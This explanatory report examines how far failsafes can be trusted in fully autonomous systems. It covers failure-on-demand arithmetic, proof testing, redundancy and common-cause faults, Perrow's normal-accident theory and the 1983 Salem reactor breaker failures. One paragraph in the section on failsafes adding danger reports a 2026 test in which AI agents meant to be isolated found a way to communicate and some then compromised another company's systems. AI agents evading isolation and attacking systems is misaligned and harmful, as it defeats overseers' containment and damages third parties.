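# Can a Failsafe Be Relied On in a Fully Autonomous System?

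## What a failsafe is and what it means to rely on one

A failsafe is a provision that brings a system to a harmless condition when a fault or danger arises. Engineers call that condition the safe state. Lifts, trains, lorries, chemical plants and nuclear reactors all have failsafes. Many of these use a weight or a spring to bring the machine to rest if it loses the energy it needs to keep running.

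A semaphore railway signal is a simple example of a failsafe. A wire from the signal box pulls a pivoted arm to "clear". If the wire breaks, the arm returns to "danger" and trains stop. In *Fail Safe*, a paper for his fellow signal engineers, Hadaway (1967) compared two versions of the arm. One points upwards for clear and falls back under its own weight. The other points downwards for clear, so it needs a counterweight, connected by a rod, to lift it back. A broken rod or a displaced pin can leave this second arm showing clear. Both versions need bearings that turn freely, which depends on maintenance as well as design.

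A shutdown valve on a pipeline uses a spring in the way the signal uses gravity. Power holds the valve open against the spring, and when the power fails, the spring pushes the valve shut. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines fail-safe as a device's ability to enter its safe state "upon specific fault conditions", such as a loss of power or of a sensor signal.

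A designer has to choose which specific faults to guard against. Hadaway drew a signal circuit designed only to save power. The signal shows green most of the time, so the circuit draws current only to turn it red, and a single broken wire gives a false green. He called the circuit impracticable, but noticed that it handles one fault better than the conventional fail-safe design. If stray current leaks in from a neighbouring circuit, Hadaway's circuit shows red, while the conventional one can show a false green. Railways accept this risk because broken wires and lost power are more common than stray current, which they keep out by careful cabling.

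To call a design fail-safe is therefore to claim that certain failures will end harmlessly, not that failures won't happen. Lundteigen warns that fail-safe design does not give a 100% guarantee even of a harmless ending. In the discussion of Hadaway's paper, a railway inspecting officer described a derailment near St Helens in Lancashire in late 1966, when a set of points with an acceptable fail-safe installation moved under a train. The investigators' best explanation required three small defects at once: a hair crack in a battery cell leaked current to earth, a badly taped joint did the same, and an overlong screw had frayed the insulation on two cables, which touched when a passing train shook them. The officer concluded that nobody could regard fail-safe as an absolute standard.

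### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-deadly

The right safe state depends on the machine. In Lundteigen's list of typical cases, an oil and gas facility shuts down, a nuclear plant keeps its cooling water running, a ship drops anchor or makes for port on reduced power, and an aircraft flies on to the nearest suitable airport. Hadaway contrasted his own industry, the railways, with aviation, which concentrates on back-ups and duplicates because an aircraft in flight, unlike a train, cannot stop when equipment fails.

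A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, usually because another channel takes over. Some aircraft systems combine the two approaches, continuing to work after one failure and disconnecting themselves after another.

A fail-deadly system works like a failsafe, except that it defaults to causing harm when a signal stops. The usual example is a nuclear command system that launches its missiles unless it keeps receiving proof that no enemy has struck first. In both kinds of system, losing the signal triggers a default that someone chose.

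### The chain from detection to a lasting safe state

The signal arm responds to a fault in its own wire, and the break itself sets off the response. Most failsafes have a harder job, because the danger arises somewhere else in the system. They need a chain of five steps. Lundteigen describes a shutdown function that protects a tank from overpressure, and it illustrates all five:

1. **Detect.** A dedicated transmitter measures the pressure in the tank.
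2. **Decide.** A controller compares the reading with a fixed limit, which lies above the level that sets off an alarm.
3. **Act.** The controller switches off its signal to a small solenoid-operated valve, and this releases the main shutdown valve.
4. **Reach the safe state.** The shutdown valve closes completely, and early enough to matter.
5. **Stay there.** The valve remains shut and tight, through a fire if need be, until someone resets it.

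All five steps have to work. If each works 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 95 times in 100. The last step is the easiest to overlook. Process plants usually require a shutdown system to hold the plant in the safe state until a deliberate reset. A machine that restarts as soon as its sensor reading returns to normal may go straight back into danger.

### Failing to act, and acting for nothing

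A demand is an occasion when the failsafe is needed. The failsafe can fail to act on a demand, or it can act when there was no danger, which engineers call a spurious trip. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classifies a fault that may cause a spurious trip as a safe failure and a fault that may block the response as a dangerous one. A "safe" failure can still hurt someone if the response itself is hazardous, as when an airbag goes off without a crash while someone is driving.

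Measures that make one of these errors rarer tend to make the other more common. Fail-safe design does so directly. If a valve closes whenever it loses power, a power loss on an ordinary day stops the plant. Railways face the same problem when they detect trains by passing a current along the rails to a relay. A train's wheels divert the current, and the signals behind it turn red. A broken rail, a blown fuse or a stolen cable also interrupts the current, so the signals turn red with no train there. In *Track circuits explained* (2019), Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, attributes the resulting delays to this deliberate design choice. The opposite error, missing a train, is still possible because crushed leaves or ice can insulate the rails from the wheels.

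Trip limits involve a similar bargain. A lower pressure limit catches more real emergencies in time, along with more harmless surges.

Redundancy, the use of several channels where one would do, lets a designer choose between the errors. Hadaway explained the choice with two relays. If their contacts are in series, either relay can break the circuit and stop the train, so dangerous failures become rarer and needless stops more frequent. Contacts in parallel have the reverse effect. Suppose that a single channel fails to act on 1 demand in 100 and trips falsely in 1 week out of 100. If the channels fail independently, which real ones do only in part, the arithmetic runs as follows:

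| Arrangement | Fails to act on a demand | Trips falsely in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two channels, either can trip | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

For safety, Lundteigen generally prefers the pair in which either channel can trip. Three channels do better than one in both columns, but they require more equipment to buy and maintain.

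### What autonomy takes away and what a fixed task adds

A fully autonomous system carries out its task with no person expected to intervene in time to prevent harm. People may still service it and read its logs, but it has no operator to notice that the failsafe has not worked and switch the system off.

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the regulator HSE, treats a basic safety alarm as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, provided that the operator responds correctly. Suppose an automatic shutdown fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and an operator with a separate alarm catches nine of every ten such failures. Harm then occurs once in every 1,000 times the shutdown is needed. Removing the operator raises that to once in every 100, unless the automatic shutdown is made ten times more reliable.

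London Transport faced this loss of supervision in the 1960s on the Victoria line, which was to have automatic driving and route-setting. The line would still have a train operator and a traffic regulator, but Hadaway did not think they adequately replaced the supervision of a driver and a signalman. Safety therefore depended more on the signalling equipment, so the engineers doubled the relays. If one stuck in the "clear" position, the other could still break the circuit. They also added a control-room warning for stuck relays.

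It is much easier to fit a good failsafe to a machine that does one job in one place than to one that might do any job anywhere. A specific purpose gives the system an operating domain, meaning the conditions and the task for which people designed and approved it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that it makes sense to discuss a system's safety only in the context of its environment, because that is where the hazards are. They note that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. Once designers know the domain, they can list its hazards and choose a worst case to design for, such as the largest credible tsunami at a nuclear site. They can also protect a reactor by setting limits on a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed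 model of the core.

But a system may leave its domain, because its surroundings change or a user gives it a job nobody had planned, while its failsafe still responds only to the hazards of the old one. Sometimes the designers defined the domain wrongly from the start. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to flaws in the requirements themselves and in the assumptions about hazards and environment behind them. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose designers had not addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor. If they are right, a failsafe can pass every test of its mechanism and still be unsuited to the environment it operates in.

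The problem is worse for a foundation model, a large AI model trained for general use that others build into their own products. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the developer typically does not know the environment in which the model will run, and so cannot do the usual hazard analysis. Giving the model one specific task nominally restores a defined domain, but something must then detect when the model leaves that domain, which adds another demand on the failsafe.

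### Three meanings of "relied on"

Relying on a failsafe can mean believing that it never fails, believing that it fails less often than a stated rate, or having good evidence for that rate. Engineering standards use the rate and the evidence, and do not assume that a failsafe never fails.

The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a failsafe that is needed no more than once a year, the level is based on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the failsafe does not work when it is needed. According to Lundteigen, the lowest level covers failsafes that fail on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. The highest covers those that fail on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is the limit of what engineers believe they can achieve. Under HSE guidance, engineers state a failure rate per hour instead if demands are more frequent or the function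 runs continuously.

So a plant may properly install a failsafe that fails one time in eleven when needed. Process plants often manage with the two lower levels because they layer several protective systems. Railway signalling has to meet the highest level because it alone sets the green light and moves the points.

A failure rate is of little use without grounds for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want any safety assessment to cover both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that answer. An engineer might claim, with 95% confidence, that a system will have less than one critical failure in a billion hours. The engineer should then expect about one in twenty such claims to be wrong.

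Hadaway distrusted this way of thinking. He asked what the engineer in charge is supposed to do when the calculated day of the accident arrives. But a failure rate does not fix a date, and a system has one whether or not its engineer calculates it. His complaint about evidence is harder to answer. The failure rate of even a simple component varies with its surroundings, its maker and the batch it came from, so figures from aircraft may not hold in a railway tunnel. A signalling installation has to last 30 to 40 years, while designs change every few years, so by the time the evidence has been gathered, it concerns an older machine than the one on sale.

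Correcting older machines is a separate problem. J. F. H. Tyler, who opened the discussion of Hadaway's paper, recalled that each advance in signalling had followed a mishap, or a mistake that could have led to one. The railways then began altering what they had already built, but the network was so large that its signalling was never fully up to date. A fully autonomous system raises two difficulties with nobody standing by: how far people can trust its failsafe in use, and who can still correct it after deployment.

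## The argument that every failsafe eventually fails

A common objection to failsafes is that anything with some chance of failing will fail if people use it for long enough. One version rests on probability alone and applies to any machine. Another, from the sociology of accidents, is that certain systems produce accidents by their nature, and that extra safety devices may even make those systems less safe.

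### The arithmetic of repeated demands

Suppose that a failsafe has the same chance p of failing at every demand, and that the result of one demand has no bearing on the next. It works on any one demand with probability 1 − p, and on n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Unless p is exactly zero, (1 − p)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the chance of at least one failure climbs towards 1. With p at 1 in 10,000, on the threshold of the highest safety integrity level, the formula gives these results:

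| Use | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, 1 demand | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| One machine, 300 demands | about 3% | 0.03 |
| 100 machines, 300 demands each | about 95% | 3 |
| 10,000 machines, 300 demands each | practically certain | 300 |

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence. In *Nuclear War*, he compared it to playing Russian roulette repeatedly. A player whose revolver has 600 chambers instead of the usual six can expect to live a hundred times as long, but the lower odds only delay death.

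The time scale can be very long, though. If a failsafe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand, it takes about 6,900 demands before a failure becomes more likely than not, or about 6,900 years at one demand a year. A long run of successes doesn't raise the chance of failure on the next demand, which is still 1 in 10,000 after 299 successes.

The chance of any failure depends heavily on the assumption that demands are independent. Suppose that 1 design in 10,000 has a flaw that makes it fail on every demand, that the rest never fail, and that nobody can tell which kind a manufacturer has chosen for its 10,000 machines. The expected number of failures is still 300, but the chance of any failure is only 1 in 10,000, because either every machine fails or none does. Real fleets fall somewhere between this case and full independence, since their failsafes share some causes of failure.

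### Falling risks and finite lives

The formula also assumes that p stays the same from year to year. If the risk instead falls fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total, the system has some chance of never failing, provided that no single year makes failure certain. If the risk falls more slowly, the total grows without limit and failure is certain in the long run.

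If a system's risk of failure is 1 in 1,000 in its first year and falls by 10% a year, the yearly risks add up to 1 in 100, and the chance of it ever failing is just under 1%. If the risk instead falls as 1/t, to half the original in the second year, a third in the third and so on, the total grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

| Yearly risk after the first year | Failure within 100 years | Failure within a million years | Failure ever |
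|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | practically certain | certain |
| Falls as 1/t | 0.5% | 1.4% | certain |
| Falls by 10% a year | 1.0% | 1.0% | just under 1% |

The middle row shows that a system can be certain to fail eventually without that mattering much in practice. For roughly its first 12,000 years, this system is less likely to have failed than the one in the bottom row, which will probably never fail. Its chance of having failed reaches 50% only after a number of years that is about 300 digits long.

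Disagreements about nuclear war depend on the same premise. Hellman thought that a small risk every day made war virtually inevitable over a century, and that halving the arsenals would not change this. In *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, published by The Strategist, Joseph Nye quoted a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance that war ever happens is 5%. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the chance of war would pass 60% within a century. Garwin's calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone can keep cutting the risk at that pace.

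Some industries have improved their safety over long periods. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* claims that every performance indicator kept by the American nuclear regulator and the industry's own institute improved over 20 years. NEI is the industry's trade body and has an interest in that result. Even if the improvement is real, 20 years is far from forever. A risk that starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls 10% a year reaches about 1 in 38 million after a century. For the risk to fall that far, failures from causes such as earthquakes and sabotage would also have to become almost impossible. If the risk levels off anywhere above zero, the probability of eventual failure again approaches 1. Risks fall because people find and correct faults, including in machines already in service, and a single machine left alone usually gets worse with age.

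The other way to escape eventual failure is to stop using the machine. Engineers who design safety controls for machinery work with a "mission time", the period for which their calculations hold, and ISO, the international standards body, normally takes this to be 20 years. At a steady risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, a machine retired after 20 years has had a 2% chance of failure. Retirement protects the public less if the owner replaces the machine with an identical one, because the exposure continues and the formula applies to the whole succession of machines.

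### Fewer demands or a better failsafe

A failsafe that has stopped working does no harm until something calls on it. The frequency of accidents therefore depends on two quantities:

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD

If a failsafe meets two demands a year and fails on 1 in 1,000 of them, an accident happens once in 500 years on average. Halving either the number of demands or the PFD stretches this to 1,000 years. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces text from the body behind IEC 61508, adds that the failsafe must be adequately independent of the equipment that creates the demands. If a single fault can both create the danger and disable the failsafe, accidents will be more frequent than this calculation suggests.

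The protection system in an American nuclear reactor can "scram" the reactor, or shut it down quickly by driving in the control rods. In 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a rule requiring extra equipment in case the rods don't go in when a scram is needed after an ordinary disturbance. The commission also recommended that operators reduce the number of automatic scrams.

NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) compared the rule's results with what the regulator had expected. For reactors made by Westinghouse, the original analysis assumed 4 automatic scrams per reactor per year, a protection system that failed 3 times in 100,000, and backup measures that failed about 5 times in 100. Multiplying the three gives an event that could melt the core about once in 170,000 years of reactor operation. The updated estimate was once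 in 2 million years. Most of the improvement came from an eightfold drop in scrams, to 0.5 a year. The estimated reliability of the protection system improved only 1.4 times, and that of the backup measures hardly changed. At reactors from two other makers, better reliability estimates for the protection system lowered the estimated risk even more than the drop in scrams did. Overall, though, the NRC concluded that the required backup equipment had reduced risk less than the recommendation to scram less often.

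The eightfold figure somewhat overstates the improvement because it leaves out scrams that operators start by hand. These had become a larger share of the total, and the NRC estimated that including them would about double the current rate of demands. Reactors also varied widely around the average. In 1999, 59 reactors had no automatic scrams, while 17 had between two and four.

The NRC also counted failures directly and found that, up to 1995, the protection systems of Westinghouse reactors had failed once in 10,182 demands, close to the 1 in 10,000 used above. (Other methods gave lower figures, and how well such a rate can be known is a separate question.) The one failure happened in 1983 at the Salem plant in New Jersey, where an operator shut the reactor down by hand 30 seconds later. A study cited by the NRC estimated that operators make a Westinghouse scram about four times less likely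 to fail.

Reducing demands helps this much only when demands are rare. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, found that the usual PFD formulas increasingly overstate the danger as demands become more frequent. The reason is easiest to see when demands are very frequent. If a failsafe breaks down unnoticed once in 50 years and a demand arrives every day, an accident will follow within about a day of the breakdown. If demands come once a week instead, the accident will follow within about a week, but there will still be one accident in 50 years. To do better, the owner has to make the failsafe break down less often or detect the breakdown before the next demand. This applies to an emergency brake that a delivery robot needs every few minutes, but not to one that it needs every few years.

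### When the failsafe adds to the danger

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the conventional approach of adding warnings and safeguards fails because the complexity of some systems makes failures inevitable. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He disputed the assumption, made so far in this report, that an engineer can add a failsafe without changing the rest of the machine.

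Perrow placed systems on two scales, interactive complexity and tight coupling, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains clearly. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see, or cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, with little slack in between. A system that is high on both scales can turn a few small, separate failures into a disaster before anyone understands what is happening. By calling such accidents "normal", Perrow meant that they are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent.

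Each added safety device is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where the builders had installed a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

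The equation for accidents therefore needs another term:

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD + accidents per year that the failsafe causes

Suppose a second failsafe cuts the rate of unprevented accidents from one in 1,000 years to one in 100,000, but itself causes an accident once every 500 years. The plant is now more dangerous, even though the second failsafe may work every time it is needed.

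The new term need not be large, and Perrow gave no general way to calculate it. Dulac and colleagues accept his point about redundancy but call his conclusion too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also reduce complexity by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, removing unnecessary parts, or loosening the coupling between the parts that remain. Nor do they need to foresee every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, which suggests that a failsafe should deal with the danger that remains after simpler changes.

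The NRC's record partly supports both sides. Under the 1984 rule, owners added safety equipment to reactors, which Perrow regarded as typical of the systems his theory describes. The equipment caused fewer needless scrams than the NRC had expected, and no protection system failed completely between 1984 and the review. This counts against the idea that new safeguards generally bring new trouble, although the review covered only one type of accident and the NRC was assessing its own rule. But the NRC also reported an interaction that nobody had considered when it wrote the rule. Plants had begun to keep fuel in the reactor for longer for economic reasons, and this sometimes distorted the fuel assemblies. Control rods then went in slowly or not all the way.

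A fully autonomous system is tightly coupled in at least one respect, because no person can step in between a fault and its consequences. Whether it is also interactively complex depends on its task and design. A lift is not interactively complex, but Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that AI agents are, and that lawmakers should treat their failures as normal. He cites a test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents interacted in a way their developer had not planned, as Perrow's theory would predict. We cannot tell from one incident how often such failures will happen.

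### Organisations that rarely fail

A group of researchers at Berkeley began from the opposite observation, that some dangerous organisations hardly ever have a disaster. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, along with air traffic control and the management of an electricity grid. They were surprised that carriers performed so well, because almost the entire crew changes every 40 months or so and much of what the crew needs to know isn't written down.

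The researchers attributed the performance to how people on board worked. Crews trained continually, and experienced petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior, and was not punished for being wrong. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers found that the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, later used the term "collective mindfulness" for the kind of shared attention they thought kept such organisations reliable from moment to moment.

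Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert their aircraft. Roberts counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous business still allowed to operate would pass this test. Carrier landings, the best-known example, have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

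The reliability that the Berkeley group described comes largely from people who notice that something looks wrong and stop the work, but a fully autonomous system has nobody in that role while it is running. The organisation that designs and maintains the machine can still learn from experience and encourage its staff to report problems. That may lower both the demand rate and the PFD, but it can't rescue a particular machine once its failsafe has failed to act.

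The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The limits of safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better than the optimists', even though no weapon had ever gone off by accident and no false alarm had started a war. His evidence was a series of close calls that he found in formerly classified archives.

A close call is hard to interpret because it shows both that a safeguard was needed and that it worked. Hellman reported 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980. One of the more serious ones lasted six minutes before anyone discovered the error, and some submarine-launched missiles would take less than ten minutes to arrive. This record can support optimism, because the safeguards worked every time, or pessimism, because they had to work thousands of times in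 18 months. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what ended each alert. If a designed check caught the error, an autonomous system could have the same check, but if an officer simply didn't believe the screen, the episode is no evidence that an autonomous system would have stopped.

### One system on one mission

Someone who sends out one machine to do one job needs to know how many times the failsafe will be needed and how likely it is to fail each time. The claim that every failsafe eventually fails includes neither number. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 each time, the risk is 0.01% for a mission that needs the failsafe once and about 3% for one that needs it 300 times. Whether 3% is acceptable depends on the harm. It might be reasonable for a warehouse robot that would crush some boxes, and absurd for a machine that could poison a town.

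A regulator overseeing 10,000 such machines should expect 300 failures, even if each owner is right that their own machine will probably be fine. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance who will deal with a failure and how much damage to allow from a single one.

Perrow's theory gives no failure rate for a single mission, but it gives a reason to distrust calculated rates. The NRC acknowledged a similar problem with its own estimates, which came from a model of the protection system's parts that might not include every way the system could fail. If the model has missed an interaction, the true p is higher than the figure in the safety report, so even the first mission is riskier than calculated.

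## Hidden faults, testing and shared causes of failure

The chance that a failsafe fails when it is needed depends on how often it breaks down, how long the breakdown goes unnoticed, and whether its backup breaks down with it. Engineers use a short formula for the first two factors and a correction for the third. The record of American nuclear reactors suggests that the correction usually matters most.

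### Why a broken failsafe can go unnoticed

A shutdown valve that has seized open looks the same as a working one, because a working valve also stays open for nearly the whole year. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, calls such faults dormant. A fault that closes the valve is noticed immediately because the plant stops, but one that keeps it from closing stays hidden until the valve is tested or needed to close. Fail-safe design makes some of these hidden faults obvious. For example, a valve that closes when it loses power reveals the loss at once, but this design does not reveal a seized stem.

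Many devices also test themselves, which works well for electronics but much less well for moving parts. The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group that advises on IEC 61508, gives example failure rates in *SIL Calculations* (2024). By these figures, automatic checks catch 99.6% of the dangerous faults in a processor, 62% of those in a pressure sensor and only 16% of those in a valve. The most reliable way to test whether a valve will close is to close it, which interrupts the work.

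Hauge and colleagues distinguish self-tests that shut the system down when they find a fault from those that only raise an alarm. In a fully autonomous system, an alarm has no effect until somebody reads it, so the designer may have to choose automatic shutdown and accept more unnecessary stops. Maintenance staff sometimes notice a stuck sensor or a bypassed detector in passing, but the handbook warns that this happens less often on unmanned and undersea installations.

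### The average PFD of one channel

A proof test is a periodic test that looks for the remaining hidden faults, so that someone can repair them. Let λ be the rate at which dangerous hidden faults arise, and T the time between proof tests. If the rate is constant and the last test left the device in perfect order, the chance that it has failed by time t after the test is:

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation is good as long as λt is below about 0.1. The chance therefore climbs in nearly a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand can come at any moment in between, so the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is half the final value:

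average PFD ≈ λT/2

*Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) reaches the same result with a different argument. On average a fault arises midway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval.

Take a device with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which amounts to one dangerous hidden fault in about 57 years. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours:

average PFD ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00876, or about 0.9%

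If nobody tests the device for ten years, the chance that it has failed by then is 1 − e^(−0.1752), or 16%. For a device that nobody can test after deployment, such as a mine built to disable itself, T is its whole working life.

Testing more often lowers the PFD without any new equipment. Monthly testing would lower this device's PFD to 0.07%. A machine that uses its emergency brake for ordinary stops tests the brake many times a day, but this does not test the sensor that has to detect the danger.

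The calculated PFD is only as accurate as the value of λ. Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers often claim failure rates a tenth or less of those seen in operation, partly because they leave out failures they attribute to the user. Because the PFD is proportional to λ, a device that fails ten times as often as its manufacturer claims is also ten times as likely to fail on a demand as calculated. IEC 61508 also calls for calculating only random hardware failures, which come from natural wear, and controlling mistakes in design, software, installation and maintenance through good procedures. The handbook argues for estimating the effect of these mistakes too, since they can be the largest cause of failure.

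### The four safety integrity levels

The table gives all four IEC 61508 levels for infrequent demands. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD, so a failsafe with a factor of 100 stops 99 dangers out of 100.

| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
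| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

The device in the example reaches level 2 with a yearly test, but just before each test the chance that it has failed is 1.7%, which is in the level 1 range. Hauge and colleagues point out that a device can meet a target on average and still miss it at its worst moment. This matters if demands tend to come late in the interval between tests, for instance because the rest of the machine is also due for service.

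A device's level therefore depends partly on its maintenance schedule. Green and Bell calculate the PFD of a similar device with a slightly lower failure rate. Testing it every two years instead of every year raises the PFD from 0.7% to 1.4%, which drops it from level 2 to level 1 even though the device itself hasn't changed.

### Tests that miss some faults

The formula also assumes that a proof test finds every fault. Green and Bell say finding every fault is often difficult because testers may not reproduce normal operating conditions, look for blockages in the pipes that lead to a sensor, or check that a valve has closed fully. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. The detector passes even if dirt has blocked the main openings, where gas from a real leak would enter. Similarly, a valve may close properly in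 a test but lack the force to close against the high pressure of an emergency.

Let C be the share of hidden faults that the test can find. The other faults stay in the device until someone replaces or completely overhauls it, after a longer time T₂:

average PFD ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λT₂/2

If the yearly test finds 90% of faults and the owner renews the device every ten years, the example becomes:

0.9 × 0.00876 + 0.1 × 0.0876 = 0.0166, or about 1.7%

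The PFD has nearly doubled. The 10% of faults that the test misses now contribute more to it than the 90% that it finds, because each missed fault can stay hidden ten times as long. Running the same kind of test more often would not find these faults.

Testing can also disable a device that was working. Hauge and colleagues' list of human errors includes leaving a safety function switched off after maintenance and leaving shut the small valve that connects a sensor to the process. The device then stays out of action until somebody checks it again.

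### Adding a second channel

Suppose the owner installs a second, identical device, and either one can bring the machine to its safe state alone. If the two fail independently and the owner tests both at the same time, the chance that both are dead at time t is about (λt)². The average over the interval is:

(λT)²/3 = (0.01752)²/3 ≈ 0.000102

One device had a PFD of 0.00876, so the pair is 86 times better. (Squaring 0.00876 would suggest 114 times, but that ignores the fact that both devices are at their worst together, just before the test.)

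Real devices share a building, a power supply, a designer and a maintenance crew. Engineers allow for this with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's faults that disable the other channel as well. The independent faults then arise at a rate of (1 − β)λ and the shared ones at βλ. A second channel gives no protection against a shared fault, so the old formula for one channel applies to that part:

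average PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 10%, the sum is:

(0.9 × 0.01752)²/3 + 0.1 × 0.01752/2
= 0.000083 + 0.000876
= 0.000959

The gain has fallen from 86-fold to about ninefold, and shared faults make up 91% of what remains. The gain depends heavily on β:

| Share of faults that strike both channels | Average PFD of the pair | Gain over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 86 times |
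| 1% | 0.019% | 47 times |
| 5% | 0.053% | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.096% | 9 times |

A third channel would hardly help, because it would shrink the first term of the sum almost to nothing but leave the second unchanged. In this simple model, the gain from adding channels can never exceed 1/β, or tenfold when β is 10%. The owner would do better to make the channels less alike, with different mechanisms, separate power supplies and different maintenance dates. This also has limits, particularly in software, where programs written by separate teams can still share faults.

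The value of β is often a guess. The 61508 Association says that engineers typically take the most cautious figures without properly evaluating the equipment, so a carefully separated pair may do better than the last row of the table indicates. However, anyone who claims a β of 1% is claiming to know that 99 out of 100 faults will affect only one of two identical machines.

### The corrections in a full shutdown function

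The 61508 Association works through an example of a system that protects a plant against high pressure. Three sensors measure the pressure, and any two can trigger a shutdown. Duplicated electronics send the shutdown signal to two valves, either of which can close the line. The first calculation, which assumes yearly tests, gives a risk reduction factor of 777.

That calculation uses the beta factors for a simple pair throughout. The standard requires a factor 1.5 times higher where two channels out of three must work, because a shared fault can then cause a failure by disabling only two of the three. This correction lowers the risk reduction to 717.

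The association next assumes that tests find 90% of hidden faults in the sensors, 98% in the electronics and 85% in the valves, where the usual test doesn't check for internal leaks. Risk reduction falls to 295, a figure consistent with renewing the equipment every ten years. By this estimate, the system is about 2.6 times as likely to fail as in the first calculation.

All three results lie within level 2, so a certificate that states only the level would be the same for each. The two valves account for about 80% of the final PFD, and the electronics for less than 0.1%. A better test of the valves would therefore lower the PFD, while extra processors would barely change it. However, the electronics figure covers only hardware, not errors in the program.

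### Two silent failures at Salem

The automatic shutdown of the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey depended on two circuit breakers in series. Current through both held up the control rods, so if either breaker opened, the rods would drop and stop the reactor. In February 1983 both breakers failed to open, twice in four days.

NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis, describes both events. On 22 February, with the reactor starting up at 20% power, the water level in a steam generator fell and the protection system ordered a shutdown. Neither breaker opened, but operators had seen the falling level and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. The investigation concentrated on why they had done so and missed the fact that the breakers had failed. On 25 February, at 12% power, the same thing happened, and this time the operators took 25 seconds. (A bulletin that the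 regulator issued the same day put it at about 30.)

According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the plant's owner discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when questions from the regulator led staff to recheck a computer printout. By then the operators had restarted the reactor without a working automatic shutdown. A demand on a safety system normally reveals a hidden fault, but here the operators acted so quickly that no one noticed it.

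Plant staff had been tripping each breaker every two months through the mechanism that the automatic signal used, and every week through a separate mechanism. NRC judged these tests ineffective at finding this kind of failure. Both breakers had even worked in real shutdowns on 20 February. If each had the failure rate in the example above, a given breaker would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing within the next two days, and two independent breakers would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing.

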